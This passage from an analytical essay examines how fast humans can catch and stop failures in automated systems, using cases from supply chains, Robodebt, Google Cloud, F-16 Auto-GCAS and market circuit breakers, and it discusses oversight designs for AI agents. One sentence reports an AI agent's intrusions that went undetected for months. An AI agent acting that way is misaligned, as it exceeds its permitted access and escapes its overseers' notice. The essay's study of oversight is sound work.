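Real supply chains show the same growth in orders. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how executives at Procter & Gamble found that distributors' orders for Pampers nappies varied surprisingly widely, although sales in shops varied only moderately. The paper also cites studies that found more than 100 days of stock between the factory and the shelf in the grocery supply chain.

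Lee and colleagues analyse four causes that don't require anyone to forget an order. One is that each firm forecasts demand from the orders it receives. Suppose every firm wants four weeks of expected demand in stock or on order, and expects next week's demand to match this week's. When a retailer's sales rise from 100 to 110 a week, it orders 110 to replace what it sold and 40 to raise its stock, 150 in total. The wholesaler sees demand rise by 50 and orders 150 + 4 × 50 = 350. The factory sees demand rise by 250 and plans to make 350 + 4 × 250 = 1,350. The next week the retailer's order falls to 110, and by the same rule the wholesaler orders nothing.

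Firms also place orders in batches. If many of them run their planning software at the start of the month, a supplier gets most of its orders in a few days and very few for the rest of the month. Discounts have a similar effect, because customers stock up while prices are low. When a product is scarce, customers order more than they need. If a supplier fills only half of each order, a shop that needs 100 units will ask for 200, and may cancel the extra when supplies recover.

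All this makes errors harder to notice. The factory manager in the example can't tell from an order for 350 units whether people want 350, 110 or none. The manager has plenty of time to ask, but may see no reason to, because a big order looks like good news.

### Three slow failures

In the cases below, people had months or years to respond. The dates of the first errors and warnings at Nike and Zillow are approximate, and the claim that Nike had an early warning comes from investors who sued the company.

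| | First warning | Errors begin | New errors stop | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike's planning software | Before June 2000 | June 2000 | By November 2000 | Clears excess stock by about November 2001 |
| Zillow's home buying | Spring 2021 | Mid-2021 | October 2021 | Expects to sell most homes by mid-2022 |
| Robodebt | Late 2014 | July 2015 | November 2019 | Refunds from July 2020 |

Each warning came before the errors or at about the same time. That makes the later delays look worse than they may have seemed to the people involved, because most new systems have problems and most of those problems don't ruin anyone.

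### Nike loses track of its orders

Nike began using demand-planning software from i2 in June 2000. Retailers ordered shoes six months ahead and manufacturing ran on a nine-month cycle, so there seemed to be plenty of time to catch mistakes. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which is based partly on shareholders' court filings, reports that the system ignored some orders to factories, duplicated others, and deleted ordering data after six to eight weeks, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make. Like Sterman's players, they lost track of orders they had already placed, though the cause was deleted records rather than forgetting. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* reports that some duplicates arose because people entered orders in both the old system and the new one.

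Nike says it fixed the problems by November 2000, about five months after they began. The fix didn't remove the shoes that factories had already made. On a nine-month cycle, a wrong order from June would produce shoes around the following March. The Los Angeles Times article *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste* puts the excess at 5 million pairs, while popular models ran short. Nike flew some shoes in to meet late deliveries, which investors said cost an extra $3.25 to $7.25 a pair.

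In December 2000 Nike told investors to expect strong profits. Ten weeks later it cut its forecast for the quarter by about a third, and its chief financial officer said the company hadn't anticipated the disruption's effect. Investors sued, claiming that executives had known. The judge, King (2002), dismissed the complaint in *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* but let them file a new one. King accepted that the investors had described in enough detail what the software project's managers knew, but not how this knowledge reached the executives. Someone at Nike had detected the problem, but it is unclear when anyone understood what it would cost.

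The harm was limited. Nike (2001) reported that its annual profit rose by 1.8%, although profit in the worst quarter fell by a third. The company expected to be selling off excess shoes until about November 2001. It also blamed weak demand for part of the fall in American shoe sales. CIO reports that Nike moved most of its shoe planning to another system in spring 2001, and that people now check whether the computer's forecasts make sense.

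### Zillow buys 18,000 homes

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It used an algorithm to help set its offers, and had to predict prices three to six months ahead. Zillow (2021) told investors that it had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

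Fortune (2022) reports that Zillow's algorithm was already struggling in spring 2021, when the market overheated and Zillow was buying faster than ever. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes, or about 3,200 a month, and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). If a home takes four months to renovate and resell, a company buying at that rate will have bought nearly 13,000 homes before it knows how much it made on the first. It could learn sooner from the prices of similar homes nearby, but those don't show what its own homes will sell for.

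People reviewed Zillow's offers and may have made them worse. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports investors' allegation that the company missed its buying targets in June 2021 because its algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) summarises their claim that managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's offers to catch up with competitors. If so, Zillow overcorrected by raising its offers shortly before the market changed. Zillow itself blamed unpredictable prices and a shortage of renovation workers.

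Zillow paused new purchases on 18 October and announced on 2 November that it was closing the business. By then it held about 9,800 homes, and RISMedia (2021) reports that it had contracts for 8,200 more. Zillow wrote down the homes it held by $304 million, or about $31,000 each. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but hadn't yet paid for. Almost half of the expected loss was therefore still to come when Zillow decided to stop.

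The final loss was probably smaller than Zillow had expected. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) said it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than it had projected.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted more than four years, although government lawyers had warned about it before it began. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures for many people. The scheme divided the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

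Averaging income over a year gives the wrong result whenever income is uneven. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Their average income over the year is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights, this adds up to a bill for A$2,600 that the person doesn't owe.

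The scheme also asked people to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. A planner could have found the flaw with the example above, and many people did find it. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, set out the warnings in detail:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department advise that averaging doesn't fit the law | The government approves the scheme without changing the law |
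| Early 2017 | Recipients and journalists report false debts; the Ombudsman investigates | The scheme continues with changes to its letters and procedures |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone can't prove a debt | The government doesn't appeal and keeps using it |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm gives draft advice that the method is unlawful | The department leaves the advice in draft |
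| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that the method is unlawful | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

The government stopped 32 months after the tribunal ruling and almost five years after the first legal advice. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, an average of A$34 million a month over the 52 months since the pilot. It had collected about A$751 million of the total. The government refunded the money, but a refund couldn't undo all the harm. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

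The people who understood the problem mostly lacked the power to stop it. The department's lawyers could only advise. The tribunal member could cancel one person's debt, but without an appeal the ruling didn't bind the government in anyone else's case. Ministers and senior officials could have ended the scheme in a day, but doing so meant giving up expected savings and admitting that they had collected money unlawfully.

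### Is a refusal to act just a long delay?

A failure can go uncorrected because it happens too fast to stop, because nobody sees it, or because the people who see it don't act. In all three cases the time margin is negative, meaning that harm occurs before people respond. PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds. Zillow didn't know what its homes were worth until after it had bought them. Australian officials took years to act on advice they already had.

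Of these cases, more time would have helped only at PocketOS, where someone could have stopped the deletion if it had taken nine hours. If Zillow had taken twice as long to buy and sell homes, it would have learned of its losses later too. Nothing suggests that Australian officials needed more time to think.

Late detection, as when Anthropic took months to find one of its own AI agents' intrusions, and slow approval both fit the time margin, since they only lengthen the response latency. A refusal is different, because it may never end. Robodebt's latency looks like a measurable 52 months only because the government eventually stopped. Someone estimating it in 2018 would have had no sensible number to use. It is clearer to separate whether people act from how long they take:

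chance of stopping the harm in time = chance that anyone acts × chance that they are in time if they act

Suppose an organisation has a 40% chance of ever acting on a serious warning and, if it does act, a 90% chance of being in time. Its overall chance of acting in time is 36%. More time might raise the 90% to 99%, but that would raise the overall chance only to about 40%. Doubling the chance that it ever acts would raise the overall chance to 72%.

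The two chances aren't completely independent. A long wait can wear down the people raising the alarm, and the longer a faulty scheme runs, the more embarrassing it is to stop. Delay can also help if it brings in a court or a newspaper. But authority and willingness have to be estimated separately, and past response times are a poor guide to them because they come only from cases where somebody acted. Drills don't help much either, since nobody loses money or reputation by stopping one.

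## Can the gap be closed?

When people are willing to act but too slow, designers can slow the harm or help people respond faster. If neither is enough, an automatic safeguard can act first and leave people to deal with the results. These measures all slow the system or cost money, and safeguards occasionally cause accidents.

### Making harm slower

The simplest way to slow harm is to cap how fast a system can act. With a cap of 10 deletions a second, the developer who lost 48,000 files to a script could have stopped it after 30 seconds and lost only 300. But the cap would also have slowed ordinary work. Deleting the 7,332 files the developer did want gone would have taken 12 minutes instead of 14 seconds.

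A cap also has to limit the right quantity. PocketOS lost its whole database to a single command, which would pass any limit on commands per second. Only a limit on how much one command can delete would have stopped it.

A buffer is a reserve that a failure has to use up before it does serious harm. If a cooling system holds 600 litres of spare water and a leak drains 20 litres a minute, the water will last 30 minutes. A second tank of the same size would double that, but it wouldn't help if operators learned of the leak only when the water ran out. Even with one tank, an alarm at 540 litres would sound after three minutes and leave operators 27 minutes to respond.

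Designers can also delay an action so that people can cancel it, as Railway did by giving customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. A delay shorter than the time people take to respond doesn't help them, though it can greatly affect machines.

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through a coil of about 38 miles of optical fibre. Suppose an investor has left an order there to sell shares at the price midway between the best buying and selling prices on all exchanges, currently $10.00. If prices elsewhere jump and the midpoint rises to $10.02, a very fast trader might, without the delay, see the change before IEX does and buy the shares at the old price. The delay gives IEX time to raise the investor's price first.

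A person in a reaction test takes about 660 times as long as this 350-microsecond delay to press a button. The delay also doesn't reduce the rate at which a faulty program's orders arrive. If a program sends 1,500 orders a second, roughly Knight Capital's rate of trading, the cable holds about half an order on average, and the exchange still receives 1,500 a second, each 350 microseconds later.

Software companies often use *staged release*, in which they give a change to a few users or one region, watch for problems, and then extend it to more users. A fault that would cost $1 million an hour across all customers costs about $10,000 an hour if only 1% of them have it. Staged release takes longer, and it works only if the fault appears in an early stage. If the fault affects one user in 10,000 and the first stage has 1,000 users, the chance that any of them will encounter it is only about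 10%. For a 95% chance, the stage would need about 30,000 users.

### Google Cloud's 40 minutes

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, failed worldwide because of code that had already gone through a staged release. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reprints Google's full report. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota.

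On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The code had a bug that made it crash on blank fields, but the faulty part didn't run during the release because only a certain kind of policy change would activate it. On 12 June, someone entered a policy change with blank fields. Google's databases copied the change to every region within seconds, instead of in stages as with the code, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

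| Time since the policy change | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are assessing the incident |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and are preparing the stop control |
| 25 minutes | The stop control is ready |
| 40 minutes | They have finished rolling it out, and smaller regions start to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public report |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | The slowest region has recovered |

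Engineers needed only 10 of the first 40 minutes to notice the problem and find its cause. The new code had a "red button" that could switch it off, but they took 15 minutes to get the button ready and another 15 to roll it out. If it had been ready, they could have finished in about 25 minutes. An instant diagnosis would have saved only eight minutes.

No human response could have prevented the outage, because the faulty data spread in seconds. Google says it would have caught the fault in testing if it had put the new check behind a switch that turned it on gradually, starting with internal projects.

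The stop control didn't restore every service immediately. In some large regions, copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all depended on. Google hadn't programmed them to wait a random, increasing time between attempts, so engineers had to slow the restarts, much as grid operators reconnect customers in small groups. Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Google's first short report, reprinted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*.

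Customers learned of the problem later than Google did. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that several of the company's alarms went off together about 21 minutes after the policy change, and that the on-call engineer got at least 17 alerts within minutes. Google's public report was late because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers got no warning because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

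### Stopping without a diagnosis

Google's red button switched off one feature, so engineers had to identify the faulty feature before they could use the button. A control that stops the whole system lets engineers skip this step, but it also stops the features that work.

Suppose stopping costs $100,000, and waiting for a diagnosis would let a real failure do another $2 million of damage. Stopping before the diagnosis is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 5%. An operator who waits to be sure will usually stop too late. But if operators stop at a 5% chance, 19 of every 20 such stops will be unnecessary. Operators will therefore not stop early if their company blames them for unnecessary stops, even if they have formal authority to stop.

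Drills can reveal problems unrelated to how fast people react. American stock exchanges regularly rehearse *market-wide circuit breakers*, which stop trading in all shares after a large fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several trading firms, describes preparations in 2019 for a test of how to reopen after a full-day closure. The exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways and that a shared price-reporting system would reject some closing prices during a halt. They had fixed both problems by the end of March 2020, a month in which the breaker stopped trading four times.

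Before each of those four halts, the exchanges opened a conference call with one another and kept it open until trading had fully resumed, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), an order that made the current circuit breaker rules permanent. Falling prices had given staff time to prepare, whereas Google's engineers had no warning.

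### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

Better warnings did not stop F-16 fighter pilots from flying into the ground. These crashes, in which the pilot was often disoriented or unconscious, caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Engineers had added six warning systems over the years, but the accident rate per flying hour hadn't changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who were conscious ignored the warnings or switched them off because they often came too early.

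In September 2014, the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up. If that path would hit the highest ground ahead, the software takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot.

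The designers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, when a pilot could no longer recover unaided. Acting earlier would interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Because the system waits, it can treat almost any aircraft that gets so close as one in trouble.

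*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots had switched off earlier systems that annoyed them, and they can disable this one too.

Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. His F-16 dived, and his instructor knew that the student couldn't wake up in time. Less than four seconds before impact, the aircraft's automated system rolled it upright and made it climb. In an earlier case, the pilot was conscious and helped the system by pulling up at 7 G. He recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have by itself.

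The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in promoting the system, and each reported save depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered anyway. That judgement is hardly in doubt in the student's case. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is much harder to check.

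### When pauses leave buyers without prices

Designers of trading safeguards have a harder problem, because a falling price may be correct. In 2012 the SEC approved a rule to replace the single-stock circuit breakers it had introduced after the 2010 crash. The new rule, described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the stock can't trade within the band, trading pauses for five minutes.

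On the morning of 24 August 2015, after markets abroad fell, these rules caused 1,278 pauses. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that about 85% of them were in exchange-traded funds. Each fund holds a collection of shares, and investors trade shares in the fund itself. Professional traders normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

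That morning they often couldn't tell what the holdings were worth. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares that the funds held didn't start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening because of other safeguards against sudden falls. Suppose half of a fund's holdings have fallen 5%, and the other half haven't started trading but could have fallen by anything from 0% to 20%. The fund could then be down between 2.5% and 12.5%. Cautious buyers will offer a price that assumes a loss close to 12.5%, and anyone who has to sell immediately must accept it.

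Late openings in New York can't explain all the volatility, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, and its shares are listed on a different exchange. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse by halting and reopening trading in different ways.

The rule for calculating price bands also had a flaw. An analysis in the SEC's files showed that most of the pauses were in securities that had no trade in the opening auction. For those securities, the exchanges calculated the first band from the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund closed at $39 the day before, and the only offers are to buy at $20 and sell at $40. A 10% band around the midpoint of $30 runs from $27 to $33, so a sensible trade at $38 would be outside it. In July 2016 the exchanges began using the previous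 closing price instead.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell during it. This pushes prices closer to the level that triggers the halt, so more traders sell. Economists call this a *magnet effect*, and if it is strong enough, the early selling can itself trigger the circuit breaker.

Events in China seemed to show this in January 2016. A new circuit breaker there stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, the index reached the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33 p.m., after only about six more minutes of trading. A Quartz article republished by the World Economic Forum (2016) reports that on 7 January the market closed for the day after 14 minutes of trading in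 total. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

The United States had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997, its market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for 30 minutes after the market fell 4.5%. When trading resumed, the market fell to about 7% below the previous day's close within 24 minutes and shut for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the threat of closing for the day and limits that were low and close together may have added to the selling after the first halt.

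Neither case proves that the breaker caused the selling, because investors also had other reasons to sell. The American rules now halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. These rules first halted trading in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
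|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that the evidence didn't support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that prices kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either limit. This argument is weak because a magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall before a halt, not where they settle afterwards. Better evidence against the effect comes from 11 March, when the index fell by 6.07%, close to the first limit, and then stopped falling.

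The SEC agreed that the halts had worked as designed and apparently done no harm, but found the evidence on whether they reduced volatility inconclusive. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, which left no earlier trading for comparison. Prices usually vary most just after the market opens, so they would probably have become calmer without the halts.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best theoretical case for a magnet effect. In its model, investors can't trade during a halt, so they have to bear whatever risk their shares carry. As a halt becomes more likely, they will hold shares only at a lower price, which brings the market closer to the limit. The model predicts that volatility rises and large falls become more likely as the market approaches the limit.

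They found this pattern in trading of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. But markets that fall sharply also become volatile for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the breaker contributed. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen told Vereckey that the March 2020 data showed no obvious signs that the market had stopped working, so it might have been fine without the halts.

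Other studies disagree on whether markets speed up as a halt approaches. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 appeared to fall faster as they neared the limit. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short pauses on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as a pause approached.

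The length of the halt could explain part of the disagreement. A trader risks little by waiting out a pause of a few minutes in one stock, but has a good reason to sell now if the whole market is about to close until the next day. This would fit both Clapham's results and China's experience, but nobody has settled the question. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) concludes that the dispute over breakers has lasted nearly three decades.

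A halt also has to give people useful information. Magnani and Munro's *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* found that halts in a laboratory market could make participants better off when they received good information about the true state of the market, but could make their trading worse when the information was poor.

Chen recommends wider limits in more volatile markets. South Korea's breaker first halts trading when the KOSPI has been down at least 8% for more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that a halt on 29 July 2026 was the eighth that year. Trading stopped again on 15 October. The American breaker halted trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020. The frequency of the Korean halts suggests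 that an 8% fall is no longer exceptional in that market, though the halts may have prevented worse falls.

### The costs of a safeguard

A safeguard that acts when nothing is wrong can do harm. Fighter Sweep quotes an F-16 pilot who counted three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 hours of his squadron's flying. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100,000 hours a year would have 300 unnecessary pull-ups annually, compared with about a dozen saves in the system's recorded history. They are still worth accepting if each one usually wastes a few seconds and failing to pull up when necessary kills the pilot. They would not be worth accepting if each one shut down a power station.

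The safeguard can also break. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change overloaded the safety filter that supports all its Gemini AI models. Customers had trouble using the models for almost two hours, and engineers got their first automatic alert only after 17 minutes.

After the 2025 outage, Google decided that Service Control should "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. This is sensible for a quota, since the worst result is probably that some customers exceed their limits for a while. A safety filter that failed open would let through the requests it is meant to block. Designers have to decide in advance whether an outage or a gap in protection is worse.

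Safeguards also work only against the failures they can detect. Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground, so it can't avoid other aircraft. Mid-air collisions account for 24% of operational F-16 losses, and the Air Force's laboratory built a second system to prevent them. The laboratory then had to combine the two systems, because avoiding the ground or another aircraft could steer the pilot into the other. Similarly, load shedding could not stop the voltage failure in Spain.

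Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading after any large fall in prices, whether a malfunction or bad news caused it. This means nobody has to identify a particular failure first, but some of the halts are needless. Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. That should prevent some of those halts, but regulators would have to know beforehand what disorder looks like.

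Somebody also has to keep checking that the settings still make sense. The first American breaker, introduced in 1988, halted trading if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then a 12% drop. By July 1996, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%, so the breaker had become much more sensitive without anyone changing it. Regulators later switched to percentages and set the first halt at 10%, but the market fell about 9% in the 2010 crash and the breaker wasn't triggered. The exchanges must now test the breaker, review it whenever the market falls 5%, and report to the SEC within six months of any halt.

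### Will rivals slow down too?

A company or an army that slows its systems down may lose to a rival that doesn't. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes this argument about cyberattacks. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. A two-day wait for a person to review a repair mattered little when attackers needed a month, but the repair comes too late when they need less than a day.

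Competition is less of a problem where one authority can bind everyone. All American stock exchanges must halt trading when the market-wide circuit breaker is triggered, so none can win business by staying open. No regulator can bind hostile states or criminals in this way.

Some safeguards also barely slow a system down. Auto-GCAS lets the pilot fly as low and fast as before until the last second, so an enemy without it gains almost nothing. Similarly, a cap set well above a system's normal rate slows the system only when something unusual is happening.

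The Cipher Brief article recommends treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones, and slowing a system or narrowing its task where human review has to be genuine. A defender could let software patch an isolated computer immediately and have a person check the patch afterwards, because the old version is easy to restore. A missile strike can't be undone, so the same reasoning doesn't support letting software launch one.

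## Where can human oversight work?

People can oversee an automated system at four points: they can set limits and test it before use, approve its actions one by one, watch it run and stop it if necessary, and review and restart it after a failure. A system may leave no time for one of these but plenty for another.

### Before, during and after a failure

People who set limits and test a system work before a failure starts, so they don't have to react quickly during one. They do need enough time before launch. Limits can prevent even very fast harm if they take effect within the time to harm. For AI agents, *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification of what the agents may do and where they must pause for a person. Separate software enforces the specification, so the limits don't depend on the agents' restraint. A limit fails if nobody foresaw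 the kind of harm, or if it isn't connected to anything that can stop the system, as with Knight Capital's $2 million limit.

When a person must approve each action, the system can hold the action until they respond, but harm may occur during the wait. If a leak will empty a tank in ten minutes, someone must approve closing the valve before then, even if the request first sits in a queue. Approval can prevent any harm that a reviewer can recognise from one request. It fails when reviewers approve by habit, or when the harm comes from many actions that each look harmless.

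A person who monitors a system and can stop it needs a positive time margin in the full sense, because the system is already acting and stopping it prevents only later harm. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) call this "trivial monitoring" if the person can only stop the machine. In their example, a driver can take or ignore the one route a program suggests. A more involved driver could choose among several routes, or answer the program's questions while it plans. Being able to do more than stop the machine matters most when stopping is also dangerous, as in an aircraft, where the crew need some way to steer.

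An emergency stop can also fail because nobody has worked out when to use it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that designers have to specify the triggering events in advance, which is hard for agents that work in unfamiliar situations.

Reviewing and restarting comes too late for the first harm, but it can keep a loss from becoming permanent and prevent a repeat. For a repeat, the margin is

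time until the failure recurs − time to find and fix the cause

The Salem reactor's staff had three days between its two failed automatic shutdowns, but they couldn't use that time because they hadn't noticed the first failure. Review also fails if the harm is irreversible because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, people can only return a system to a safe state if one still exists.

### A power grid and a shoe company

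The South Australian blackout of 2016 and Nike's planning failure of 2000 show how differently these four points work in a fast system and a slow one.

| | South Australian grid | Nike's planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and tests | Months to check wind-farm settings and restrict imports | Months to test the software and cap its orders |
| Approving single actions | Impossible during the collapse, since load shedding has to work within a fraction of a second | Possible, since orders took months to produce shoes |
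| Watching and stopping | Under 8 seconds from the first wind-farm cut to the loss of the link, then half a second | About 5 months until Nike fixed the problems |
| Review and restart | First customers back in under 3 hours; wind farms change their settings | About a year to clear the excess shoes |

Grid operators could not have helped during the collapse, even if they had reacted faster. Better testing of the wind farms beforehand would have helped more than any alarm.

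Nike had time to respond at all four points. A planner could have compared each factory order with the orders retailers had placed six months in advance. But the software deleted old ordering data, so a later reviewer couldn't tell a duplicate order from a new one. More approval steps would have achieved little without those records.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of how much a person leaves to a machine comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a simplified version, which is roughly as follows.

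| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
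| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

At level 5, the human is in the loop, and the system waits if the person does nothing. At level 6, the human is on the loop, and the system goes ahead unless the person intervenes before a deadline.

Suppose a share p of the computer's proposals are wrong, and the person sometimes fails to respond in time. At level 6 the system then carries out some wrong actions. At level 5 it leaves out some right ones. If the person judges equally well in both cases, the veto is better when

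(1 − p) × cost of omitting a right action > p × cost of a wrong action

If 2% of proposals are wrong, a veto is better unless a wrong action does more than 49 times as much harm as failing to take a right one. A veto would probably be better for starting a spare pump, but it would not be for deleting a database, since leaving old data in place for another hour usually does almost no harm.

The veto period also has to cover slow responses. If the median response takes 10 seconds, with a log standard deviation of 0.6, designers have to allow about 40 seconds for 99% of vetoes to arrive in time.

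A veto can still be worth having because it doesn't hold up routine work. In simulations Inagaki describes of an emergency procedure for a broken tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, level 6, which gives the human a chance to veto, had the shortest expected completion time of levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. Inagaki also places the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system at level 6, since it takes control only if the pilot doesn't pull up.

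### Who should abort a take-off?

Many designers hold that a person should always have the final say, which rules out level 6 and above. Inagaki tested this principle on a decision that pilots must make within one or two seconds.

Each airliner take-off has a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At V1 or above, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide to stop, and start to close the throttles.

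In Inagaki's model, the sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can hesitate or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. Each wrong or late decision results in a loss. The model compares the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose 10% of alerts are false, a needless stop costs 1 unit, and a stop that begins too late costs 50. A computer that stops immediately at every alert before V1 loses an average of 0.1 units per alert. A pilot recognises half of the false alerts and therefore stops after 95% of all alerts. If the pilot is late in a share L of those stops, the expected loss is

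0.05 + 0.95 × 50 × L

The pilot does better than the computer only if L is below about 0.1%. If the pilot's median response time is 1.5 seconds, with a log standard deviation of 0.4, the pilot needs about 5 seconds before V1 to meet that limit. For an aircraft gaining 3 knots a second, the pilot should decide until about 15 knots below V1, and the computer after that. If a needless stop were weighted at 10 units instead of 1, the switch would come later, at about 11 knots below V1.

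Inagaki's full analysis similarly concludes that the pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. The exact switching point depends on losses and error rates that are hard to estimate, but the argument against giving one side permanent authority holds without exact figures.

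Better displays can help the pilot keep control for longer. The alert "Engine failure" means "stop" just before V1, the takeoff decision speed, and "go" just after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. A display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than shifting authority between person and computer.

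Most cockpit warnings leave more time to respond than collision warnings in cars. Inagaki (2005) reports in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that a mid-air collision warning comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact, while a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before.

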